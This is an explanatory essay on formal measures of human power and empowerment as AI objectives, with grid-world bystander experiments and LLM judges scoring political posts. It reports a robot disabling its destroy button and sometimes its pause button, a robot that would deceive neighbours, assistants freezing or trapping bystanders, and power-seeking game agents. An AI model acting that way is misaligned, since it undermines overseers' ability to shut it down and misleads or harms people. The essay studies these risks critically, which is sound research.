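Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed their measure to be a target. They imagine a robot that has a model of how the world changes and of how a person would behave in pursuit of any given goal. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the tenant's roof is sound. The person's capability C to attain goal g from state s is

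- 1 if g already holds in s,
- 0 if the process has ended without g,
- γ times the average capability in the states that may come next, in every other case.

Suppose the tenant has a 0.8 chance of filling in a repair form correctly. A correct form always leads to a repair one step later, and an incorrect form ends the process without one. If γ is 0.95, her capability is 0.95 after she submits a correct form and 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.72 before she starts. An agent that made the form easier would raise her capability but would not affect her POWER.

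Heitzig and Potham derive this rule from six axioms. For instance, capability must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and in an unfinished state it must depend only on the capabilities that may follow. The axioms require C to be an average of later capabilities but do not determine how to rescale them before and after averaging. Heitzig and Potham found no further axioms they thought easy to defend, so they chose the simplest form, which makes C a discounted probability of success.

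Individual power I then combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 called the reliability preference. Seven more axioms lead to this form in four steps.

1. The names of the goals must not matter, a higher capability must mean more power, and adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. When two situations are compared, a goal that is equally attainable in both must not affect which of them ranks higher. It follows that I is some increasing function F of a sum of terms f(C), one for each goal.
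2. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. If a person's chances at two goals go from 40 and 60 per cent to 30 and 70, the score has to rise, so f must curve upwards. Squaring does this, since 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 and 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.
3. Delaying every goal equally, which multiplies each C by the same factor, must not change which of two situations ranks higher. Only powers and logarithms pass this test, and logarithms and negative powers are undefined when C is zero. That leaves C^ζ.
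4. If a person faces two unrelated choices, their power over both together must be the sum of their power over each. The chance of attaining a goal in both is the product of the separate chances, so the combined sum is a product too, and F has to be a logarithm to turn it back into a sum.

The proof is only as convincing as its axioms. The requirement in the second step is a preference for reliability, and someone who would rather have a fair chance at many things could reject it.

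The axioms do not fix ζ, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If a person fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, I is log₂ k. If one of the k occurs purely by chance, I is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k when ζ is 2. They see these cases as mirror images, with the person all-powerful in the first and nature all-powerful in the second. This argument rests on symmetry, so the charity can learn little from it about how much its tenants value reliability.

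### One choice, three scores

Ignoring discounting, suppose the council lets a tenant choose between two flats. Whichever she wants, she can have for certain, so

I = log₂ (1² + 1²) = 1 bit.

Now suppose she chooses between two prize draws instead, each of which awards one of two flats on the toss of a coin, and all four flats are different. If she wants a particular flat, she can enter the right draw and get it half the time, so

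I = log₂ (4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses to explain why ζ should exceed 1. With ζ at 1, both choices would score 1 bit. The table adds three cases and the other two measures. In the table, each flat is a goal, the tenant makes no mistakes of her own, and the rewards used for POWER are drawn between 0 and 1.

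| What the council offers | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Goal-based power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed flat | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A choice of two flats | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| The same choice, with a 10% chance of getting the other flat | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| A choice of two draws, with four flats in all | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| One draw among four flats | 0 | 0.50 | −2 |

On the goal-based measure, a tenant who can choose her draw has no more power than one whose flat the council assigns, and a tenant who gets a flat by lot has less than either. Many people would say that being able to choose a draw gives a tenant at least some power, and on the other two measures it does.

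The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. If each draw covers one district, and the list contains only "a flat in the north" and "a flat in the south", then the tenant can attain either goal for certain and the choice of draws is worth 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly specified set of goals can distort the score, for example when some goals appear in many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal as one alternative. The designer then doesn't need to write a list, but the score still depends on how detailed the robot's model of the world is.

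The measures differ even in randomly generated situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, generated 1,000 sets of 50 random one-step situations. They set ζ to 1 and ranked the situations in each set by empowerment and by a score that rises with I. The average agreement between the two rankings was 0.58 out of 1. This probably overstates the usual agreement, because every outcome counted as a possible goal, so no useless switches inflated empowerment.

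### How many options to offer

Suppose the charity's agent runs an online housing service and can decide how many options, k, to show a tenant who wants one of them. An agent that maximised her empowerment would show as many as possible, because log₂ k always grows. Heitzig and Potham allow for mistakes by assuming that she picks the option she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at β = 3 she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. Her power is then log₂ of k times this probability raised to the power ζ, which is greatest at about

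k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β at 3 and ζ at 2, this gives 19 options.

| Options shown | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.3 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 | 1.51 |

The agent does stop adding options, as Heitzig and Potham intended, but surprisingly late. With 19 options, the tenant gets the wrong thing almost half the time. Being more careful does not help her, because the agent then shows her more options until her chance of getting the right one is again close to one half. At β = 5 it would show her 147. A higher ζ shortens the menu. With ζ and β both at 3, she would see nine or ten options and get the right one about 70 per cent of the time. A housing officer would probably still want to show fewer, so the value of ζ that seems mathematically natural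 may be too low for this use.

### Checking, promising and being switched off

An agent with this target also has a reason to ask "Are you sure?" Suppose the tenant wants the agent to do either A or B, and makes a slip 10 per cent of the time whenever she gives or confirms an order. If she confirms, the agent acts, and if she contradicts herself, it starts again. Each step delays the outcome slightly, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Her capability is 0.89 if the agent obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, and slightly less than that if it asks twice. One question is best because the agent then does the wrong thing only after two slips in a row, while further questions mostly add delay. The agent eventually obeys, since she could not attain her goal otherwise. Maximising empowerment gives an agent no reason to ask, because the measure does not account for human error.

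Promises matter for a similar reason. Suppose the council's website has two unlabelled buttons, one of which orders an inspection and the other a rent review. The tenant's empowerment is 1 bit, since each button reliably produces a different result. But she doesn't know which is which, so she gets what she wants only half the time, and her goal-based power is log₂ (2 × (1/2)²) = −1 bit. If the agent labels the buttons and commits to honouring the labels, her power rises to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that a perfectly rational person never loses power, and usually gains it, if the agent commits to what it would have done anyway. In their 2025 paper, they had the robot assume that people expect the worst of anything it has not ruled out. They said they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it was realistic.

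If somebody swapped the labels and the tenant trusted them, she would never get what she wanted, but her empowerment would still be 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a related quantity, the information that can be gained from events about which goal a person was pursuing. In their example, a person has two possible goals. One interface delivers the intended goal 90 per cent of the time, another delivers the wrong one just as often, and each delivers neither goal the rest of the time. An observer would gain 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal with either interface.

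Some of the incentives are less welcome. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button adds a little to the person's power, because they might want to pause or destroy the robot. But pressing either button also removes the power that the robot's help gives them, and destroying the robot removes it permanently. For most of the settings examined, the robot disables the destroy button, though a person who wants to be rid of the robot may not agree that keeping it makes them more powerful. The robot leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press it too often or to lose too much power while it is paused. In one simulation where the robot's help was worth 10 bits, it allowed pausing only if the chance of a pause at each step was below about 1 in 11.

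These are proofs and calculations about small invented situations with assumed probabilities of human error. Heitzig and Potham plan to find ways to estimate the measure in larger settings, and they ask independent researchers to try to make the whole approach fail. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say they do not claim that either empowerment or goal-based power is a safe objective by itself.

### What the three formulas leave out

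None of these measures accounts for how much a goal matters to the person. Under the goal-based formula, a free choice among ten paint colours adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to a tenant's power, while a free choice between staying in her home and leaving adds 1 bit. An agent that maximizes this measure and can secure only one of these choices for her would secure the choice of paint. Empowerment gives the same figures. POWER gives different ones, but they reflect the greater importance of eviction only if someone chooses the reward functions to reflect it.

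Under this measure, status matters only as a means to other outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues mention a chimpanzee's rank because it brings a wider choice of mates and more interaction. For people, part of the value of being respected comes from comparison with others. If an agent doubled the number of outcomes that every tenant on an estate could bring about with certainty, each tenant's power would rise by one bit, even though nobody's standing had changed. A designer could add "being the most respected person on the estate" to the list of goals, but it would carry no more weight than choosing a paint colour.

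Having fewer options can also make somebody more powerful. Suppose a tenants' association publicly binds itself to reject any rent increase above 2 per cent, and the landlord, who would rather settle than fight, gives in. The association has given up every settlement above 2 per cent, and a measure that counts those settlements as possible outcomes could record this as a loss of power.

Power over what other people want, which Lukes considered the hardest kind to observe, is also missing. Suppose a landlord persuades his tenants that damp is normal. The goal-based formula still includes a dry flat among the tenants' possible goals, so their score stays the same if they would be just as likely to get one if they tried. One advantage is that an agent cannot raise people's scores just by teaching them to want what is easy to provide. But the formula also does not count the landlord's success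 in keeping his tenants quiet as a loss of power. Heitzig and Potham say they have not studied people's ability to affect one another's power.

### Whether to leave out what people want

The goal-based measure deliberately leaves out what a person actually wants. The robot considers goals that people might have, without knowing or guessing which of them this person has now. Heitzig and Potham take this approach because people's goals change, observers cannot identify them reliably from behaviour, and any prediction of them is uncertain. An assistant that tries to learn a tenant's goal may wrongly conclude that she wants to move out, and then efficiently help her leave a home she wanted to keep. An assistant that keeps both options open for her doesn't need to guess which one she wants.

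Critics of approaches based on goals or preferences want machines to work from people's values instead. Ryan Lowe and colleagues made this case in a 2025 paper that Heitzig co-wrote. Alex London and Hoda Heidari start from fundamental freedoms and draw on the economist Amartya Sen's "capability approach", which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Heitzig and Potham also cite Sen as an inspiration, but Sen was concerned with capabilities that people have reason to value, and a choice of ten paint colours would not rank high among them. Both alternatives would let a system treat the tenant's home as more important than the colour of her walls.

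Heitzig and Potham object that such approaches require a machine to understand much more deeply what things mean to people, and that it is difficult to list fundamental capabilities. Their own measure shares some of these problems, because it needs a list of possible goals, which they hope to extract from language models, and a model of human behaviour that includes habits and social norms. Although it does not require knowledge of a particular tenant's wishes, it still depends on judgements about what people in general might wish for. Counting every listed goal equally is also a value judgement, which most tenants facing eviction would reject.

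As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the robot learns. The robot would mostly protect options if it learned slowly, and behave more like an ordinary assistant if it learned quickly. This would help with the paint if the tenant showed that she cared about her home. But if a tenant had stopped asking for a dry flat because she no longer expected one, the robot would learn to give that goal very little weight.

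## Maximising human power when several people are affected

Tenants share repair crews, a laundry room and the attention of a few councillors, so an agent that gives one tenant more options can easily take options from her neighbours. A measure of one person's power leaves out those losses. Researchers who built assistants around empowerment began with a simpler case, in which the assistant helps one person and nobody else is affected.

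### Assistants for one person

The assistant in *AvE* (2020) learns to raise a person's empowerment without working out what the person wants. In one illustration, a robot calculates that opening two more doors would increase a person's empowerment, so it can help before it knows where the person is going.

Empowerment takes a lot of computation to calculate, so the researchers used a proxy that takes less. Heitzig and Potham describe the proxy as based on the variance of the states a person would end up in after acting at random. This variance can rank people differently from empowerment. Suppose one person can reach two spots ten metres apart, and another can reach four spots in a row, each one metre from the next. The second person has more empowerment (2 bits against 1) but a lower variance (1.25 against 25). Chance events also increase the variance, even if people have no control over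 where they end up.

As far as its researchers knew, *AvE* was the first paper to use the idea successfully with real people in an assistance task. Unsurprisingly, its assistant did no better than one that knew the person's goal. The paper recommends the method for cases where goals are hard to infer.

In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues approximated empowerment using contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to recognise which states belong together. Their version gives less weight to later results. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant maximising this version would carry out a command at once, without asking whether the person meant it.

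Heitzig and Potham tested their goal-based measure in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The grid contained only one person, so nobody else could lose anything from the robot's help.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

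Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, a person affected by an assistant that is serving someone else. They define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference) − J(trained),

where J adds up the bystander's empowerment at every step, with later steps counting slightly less. The first J is for a reference assistant, and the second is for the assistant that has learned to help the user. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

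In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Suppose that a colleague can choose among four free rooms each day under the reference assistant, which is 2 bits, but only two under the manager's assistant, which is 1 bit. Over five days, ignoring the discount for later steps, D is (5 × 2) − (5 × 1) = 5 bits, even if the manager's assistant doesn't know that the colleague exists.

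Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such losses occur. They call an action a trade-off if it gives the user more empowerment than the reference assistant would and gives the bystander less. Suppose the trained assistant chooses trade-offs ten more times than the reference assistant does, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, for a total loss of at least 5 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently restores at most 3 bits, the bystander ends up at least 2 bits worse off. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses. It doesn't predict how often a trained assistant will choose trade-offs, so Yang and colleagues ran experiments to find out.

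### Four hundred small grids

Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, earn a point on arrival and then get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant can move the boxes, which block anyone whose route they are on. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

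| What the assistant can do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among the empowerment maximisers, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent once the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that this gave it more ways to help the user and made it less likely to get in the bystander's way. The two objectives differed by more than chance only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable.

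The ability to freeze people made the largest difference. A goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user, probably because those movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment maximiser had less reason to do this, since its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If this explanation is right, a simplified model of other people protected the bystander, and a more realistic model might remove that protection.

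In the layouts with the worst losses, Yang and colleagues also found less obvious kinds of harm. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

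Whether the trained assistant counts as reducing the trapped bystander's power depends on the reference. Yang and colleagues used an assistant that acts at random, which will sometimes free a trapped person by accident as it moves boxes. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained assistant would have caused no loss in that layout. People may well disagree about whether failing to free a stranger counts as taking away the stranger's power, but choosing a reference settles the question without any discussion.

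The rates are also hard to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small. If Yang and colleagues counted layouts that way, an assistant with haphazard effects on the bystander might score around 50 per cent, and five of the eight rates lie between 43 and 61 per cent. The rate of 96 per cent is too high to explain this way. The layouts are also not a sample of offices or hospitals, because the program that generated them placed boxes around the user to create a need for help.

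The experiments also measured something narrower than the definition. To estimate empowerment, the program tried each of a person's possible first moves, let everybody, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps, and recorded where the person ended up. The estimate therefore reflects how good a position the assistant has left the bystander in, but not what the trained assistant is likely to do to the bystander next.

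The simulated people also never adapted their behaviour. A real colleague who kept losing meeting rooms would complain, book earlier or start holding meetings in the canteen, which might reduce the loss or only hide it. Yang and colleagues name adaptive bystanders and less artificial environments as the next steps. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* presents a method that might help extend this work beyond grids, because it estimates empowerment from text interactions, including tasks on the web. But it measures the AI agent's control, and someone would have to adapt it to measure the control of the people around the agent.

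### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in a separate set of layouts where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts, a far higher rate than in the other grids.

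In those 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders earned more points, but users earned fewer. An assistant that makes its own user worse off would be hard to sell, though a hospital might prefer it to one that helps a nurse by blocking patients. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which seems unrealistic in a crowded building.

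Another weakness of a plain sum is that it ranks one person having 10 bits of power and the other having none above both having 4. An assistant that maximises the sum could remove all of one person's choices if it gave someone else enough power to offset the loss.

### Combining the power of several people

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to prevent this. Their score for the power of a whole group at one moment is

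P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is a person's goal-based power in bits, the sum runs over the people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. With ξ at 1, two people with 1 bit each score

−log₂ (1/2 + 1/2) = 0.

If one has 10 bits and the other has 0, the score is

−log₂ (1/1024 + 1) ≈ −0.001.

| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | Total | P, with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
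| 10 | 0 | 10 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With ξ at 1, the score can never exceed the power of the weakest person, whatever the others have.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, as they did for individual power. Swapping two people must not change the score, more power for anyone must raise it, and people unaffected by a choice must not influence how its options rank. A person with unlimited power must drop out of the calculation, because the aim is to prevent disempowerment. They then require either that a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one always be an improvement, or that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started with equal power. Either requirement, together with two technical conditions, leads to this formula. A reader who thinks that large gains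 to many people can justify taking away somebody's last remaining choice has reason to reject both requirements.

The formula does allow some such exchanges. Heitzig and Potham prove that when one person drops from 1 bit to 0, gains to k others who have 1 bit each cannot make up for the loss, provided that k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, one neighbour's gains cannot outweigh a tenant's loss, but two neighbours' gains can. If each of two neighbours went from a choice of two flats to a choice of eight, the score would rise even though the tenant had lost her only choice. Protecting her against gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20, and the score would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

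The formula is less strict about trade-offs between people who already have many options. Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate that when ξ = 1, taking one option from a person with many can be offset by giving two more to someone with equally many, or five more to someone with twice as many.

The score also depends on the number of people. One person with 1 bit scores 1, two such people score 0 and four score −1, because every additional person adds to the sum. This does no harm while the list of people is fixed, as it is in the paper. But if a system updated the list as people died and were born, every death would raise the score and every birth would lower it. Heitzig and Potham say that questions about population ethics and who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings. The question of who counts as human seems urgent, because the score improves when the system counts fewer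 people.

### Adding up over time and chance

A robot's choices also affect people's power later on, and it can't be sure how. Heitzig and Potham therefore calculate a long-term score,

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γⁿ 2^(−ηPₙ))^ρ],

where Pₙ is the group's score n steps from now, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and E is the average over possible futures. If η (eta) and ρ (rho) are both 1, the arithmetic works as it did for people. Ignoring the discount, two years at a score of 1 are slightly better than a year at 0 followed by a year at 10. Likewise, a certain score of 1 for one year narrowly beats an even chance of 0 or 10.

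So a designer has to settle several moral questions by choosing numbers.

| Parameter | Question it answers | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| The person's discount | How much does waiting for a goal reduce a person's power? | Slow goals count for more |
| ζ | Is one sure goal better than several uncertain ones? | Reliability counts for more |
| ξ | How far should the weakest come first? | Harder to trade one person's loss for another's gain |
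| The robot's discount γ | How much does future power count? | The robot gives up more now for later |
| η | May people be weak now in order to be strong later? | Steady power counts for more |
| ρ | How much is it worth giving up to avoid a bad outcome? | Uncertainty counts against an action more |

In practice, the values are sometimes chosen for computational rather than moral reasons. A computer can calculate L step by step, working back from later states to earlier ones, only if ρ is 1. This gives engineers a strong reason to set ρ to 1, whatever the people concerned think about risk.

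The order of the calculation also matters. The formula combines people's power at each moment, then adds up the moments. Suppose two tenants take weekly turns, one having 2 bits of power while the other has none. The group's score each week, and therefore L, is the same as if one tenant always had 2 bits and the other always had none. The paper's appendix gives an alternative that first adds up each person's power over a lifetime. With ξ at 2 and both η and ρ at 1, this alternative would score turn-taking higher. Heitzig and Potham chose to combine people first mostly for practical reasons, one being that it gives a figure for humanity's power at a given moment.

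### How the robot would treat people

The robot will usually divide money or other resources equally between two people. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove this for cases where each extra unit adds no more power than the last. If each extra unit adds more power than the last, the robot may give everything to one person. Suppose two tenants each need a lawyer who costs £1,000, and the charity has only £1,000. Giving them £500 each would help neither, so the robot would pay for one lawyer, as most people probably would. But the formula doesn't determine which tenant should get the lawyer.

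Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, such as driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. They also expect it to be cautious about giving people the means to harm themselves, and even more cautious about giving them the means to harm others. In one calculation, a person with about 100 attainable goals could ask for a pill that causes a permanent coma, and the robot would provide it only if the chance of the person taking it at any step was below about one in a million.

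The proof that the robot would usually keep its pause button working but disable its destroy button covers only one person, and the pause button looks harder to preserve with many. If 100 tenants could each press it, and each did so on one step in a thousand, somebody would press it on about 1 step in 10. If the robot still disabled the button when it was pressed on more than about 1 step in 11, as in the one-person simulation, it would disable it here even though each tenant rarely pressed it.

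It might also deceive people about one another. Heitzig and Potham give an abstract example that could describe two neighbours with a blocked drain. Each has one goal for the weekend and can either help clear the drain or leave it to the other.

| Who helps | First neighbour's chance of attaining the goal | Second neighbour's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 75% | 75% |
| Only the first | 33% | 100% |
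| Only the second | 100% | 33% |
| Neither | 17% | 17% |

If each neighbour correctly predicts what the other will do, only one helps, because a neighbour does better to stay away if the other will help and to work alone if not. But if the robot convinces each that the other won't help, both help. With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, this raises the group's score from −3.3 to −1.8, so a robot maximising that score would lie.

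Heitzig and Potham think the better outcome might justify the deception. The neighbour who would otherwise have stayed away might disagree, having lost a quarter of the chance of attaining the goal because of a false belief. The measure penalises a lie only if it leaves people less able to attain their goals, as when somebody swaps the labels on two buttons. As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

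The formula does not include the robot's own power. In another example, the robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and fewer than half of the switches have labels that a person can read. The robot gives the person the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person does, without aiming to. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if the person's power also grows.

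Heitzig and Potham present several of these predictions, including those about norms and deception, as hypotheses. Their locked-door experiment did not test how the robot would treat several people. They have announced a companion paper that is to include larger tests, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

They also suggest that independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the approach fail, could start with errors in the robot's model of the world. The robot calculates people's power from this model, so errors that inflate its estimates of their power are a particular danger. If the model overestimates how well tenants understand the council's forms, the robot will overestimate their power and have little incentive to make the forms easier.

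## Social concepts scored by a language model

The formulas for human power require a list of a person's possible goals and a model of how that person behaves, which are both hard to supply outside a small simulation. A language model can score any letter, post or conversation without them.

The work usually starts with a rubric or codebook, a set of rules for rating examples against the definition. People rate some examples by these rules. The language model that acts as judge then receives the rules in a prompt or learns from the people's ratings, and somebody checks how well its ratings match theirs. After that, a system can use the judge's scores to rank posts or to reward another model in training. The concept's meaning can shift at any of these steps, and comparing the judge's ratings with people's catches only some of the shifts.

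### From a definition to a rubric

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is a benchmark (a standard test) of whether AI agents seek power and behave unethically in text adventure games. It covers 134 games with over half a million scenes, far too many to label by hand, so the researchers had a language model do most of the labelling. As *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains, the benchmark defines an agent's power as its "ability to influence the state of the world". The labels record four sources of power: physical energy, money, effects on other people's well-being, and effects on the social status of the agent or others. The score is

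Power = (1/k) × Σ (E_energy + E_money + E_well-being + E_status),

where each E adds up the labels for one source over all the scenes in a playthrough, and the sum runs over k playthroughs.

The definition describes power as an ability, but the score counts what happens in the scenes an agent passes through, much as Dahl's New Haven study counted victories. A character who could ruin a rival but never does may get little credit for that ability. An agent may also appear to gain power by defending a servant's good name, because the score includes effects on other people's status. More accurate labels would not change either result.

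*AI Deception* (2023) reports that in the benchmark's first model results, agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, also showed a sharp trade-off between ethics and success. These results are only weak evidence about current models because the models tested are old.

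Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from a concept that political scientists measure by survey. Anti-democratic attitudes have eight parts in this literature:

- dislike of the other party's supporters (partisan animosity)
- support for undemocratic practices, such as cutting the number of polling stations in areas that favour the other party
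- approval of violence against the other party's supporters
- willingness to vote for one's own party's candidates even if they act undemocratically
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of politicised facts.

The survey questions measure a person's attitudes, but a social network has to rank posts, so Jia and colleagues rated each post from 1 to 3 by how far it would promote each attitude in its audience. That effect can't be observed in the post itself, so the codebook relied on features that a reader can see. For partisan animosity these were name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post scored 1 if it had neither, 2 if it had one, and 3 if it had both. An angry post about a real injustice could therefore count as promoting animosity. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that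 anger is sometimes appropriate, and recommend balancing several values for that reason.

The rule for undemocratic practices differs more from the survey. A post scores 3 if it supports such a practice, calls opponents names and is emotional or exaggerated. It scores 2 if it supports no such practice but has either of the other features, so an insult alone counts as some support for undemocratic practices. A polite post arguing that a party should refuse to accept an election defeat fits none of the three ratings, because the rules don't cover support without insults or emotion.

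The total score adds the eight ratings and runs from 8 to 24. A post with a 3 for partisan violence and a 1 for everything else gets 10, while a post with a 2 on any three parts and a 1 on the rest gets 11. The equal weights are a judgement about what matters, like the charity's equal weights for parking and evictions, although most calls for violence would presumably score above 1 on other parts as well.

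### Whose judgement the labels record

Two of the researchers used this codebook to rate 405 political Facebook posts. Their agreement was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is good evidence that the two people who wrote the rules could apply them consistently, but weaker evidence that a committed Republican and a committed Democrat would have given the same ratings.

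Wallach and colleagues consider three possible panels of raters for a judge that detects text demeaning a social group. Sociolinguists are trained to spot the relevant patterns of language, members of the group know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers cost less. Judges that learned from different panels could differ, even if they had the same written definition.

Raters on the same panel also disagree, and the usual ways of combining their ratings hide the disagreement. Suppose the charity wants a judge to score how threatening its letters are, from 1 to 5. If five tenants give a letter 1 and five landlords give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had found it moderately threatening. A judge trained on averages would learn to give the letter a 3, although no rater did. A majority vote also hides disagreement, because a split of six to four produces the same label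 as a unanimous panel.

*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI measurement in economics, treats remaining disagreement as a sign that the definition or the procedure may need refining. Refining helps when raters have read an unclear rule in different ways. But the tenants and landlords may disagree about what a threat is, in which case a clearer rule only decides whose view the judge will apply. The charity could at least train the judge to predict each group's ratings separately, so that anyone using the scores can see where the groups disagree.

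### What agreement with people establishes

Jia and colleagues refined their prompts for GPT-4 on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's scores agreed well with the researchers' scores overall, but not on some of the eight parts.

| What GPT-4 rated | Agreement (alpha) | Posts given the same rating as people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.73 | 90% |
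| Biased evaluation of facts | 0.51 | 56% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.32 | 97.5% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | about 0 | 72.5% |
| Total score | 0.78 | |

The researchers gave 99 per cent of the test posts a 1 for undemocratic practices, so a judge that always answered 1 would have matched them 99 per cent of the time. GPT-4 matched them 72.5 per cent of the time, so it must have given a 2 or a 3 to at least 53 posts that they rated 1. Jia and colleagues explain that posts showing undemocratic practices were too rare to calibrate the model properly. GPT-4 may also have followed the written rule, under which an insult gets a 2, while the people who wrote the rule used common sense. The problem doesn't show up in the total score because the researchers' ratings for this part hardly varied and so had little effect on their totals.

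High agreement shows only that the judge applies the rubric to posts like those in the test much as these raters did. Dell and Rambachan distinguish this from construct validity, since a procedure can faithfully implement a poor definition. If the raters and the judge both scored every insult as support for undemocratic practices, their scores would agree perfectly but mismeasure the concept.

Some researchers compare language models with each other instead of with people. Dell and Rambachan consider this weak evidence because the models have similar designs and overlapping training data, and tend to make the same mistakes. Changing the prompt can also change the results considerably. Dell and Rambachan cite a replication of labelling tasks from 21 published studies, in which a handful of rephrased prompts could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

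Their preferred remedy is to have people carefully label a random sample and use it to correct the judge's results. Suppose a judge gives the charity's 5,000 emails an average score of 6.0 for influence. On a random 200 of them, trained staff give an average of 4.5 and the judge gives 6.1, so the judge overrates by about 1.6 points, and the corrected average for all the emails is 4.4. This works even if nobody knows why the judge overrates, but it corrects only the average, which is what an economist usually needs. A system that ranks emails or trains on their scores depends on every individual score, and subtracting 1.6 from all of them doesn't change the ranking.

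### Ranking a feed by the score

Jia and colleagues also tested how using their score affects readers. They randomly assigned 1,380 supporters of the two main American parties to different feeds of 60 real posts, or to no feed. Participants then rated their warmth towards each party's supporters from 0 to 100, and the researchers reversed the ratings of the other party's supporters to measure animosity. The table compares each group with participants whose feed showed the posts with the most likes, comments and shares first.

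| Feed | Difference in animosity (points) |
|---|---|
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| High-scoring posts removed and replaced | −4.5 |
| High-scoring posts hidden behind a warning | −3.2 (may be chance) |
| Balance of left and right | −1.0 (may be chance) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Putting the newest posts first worked about as well as moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom, and it needed no definition, raters or language model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against ranking by popularity than for ranking by this score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this result but point out that platforms may want to keep choosing what people see. Their re-ranked feed did not significantly reduce the time people spent reading.

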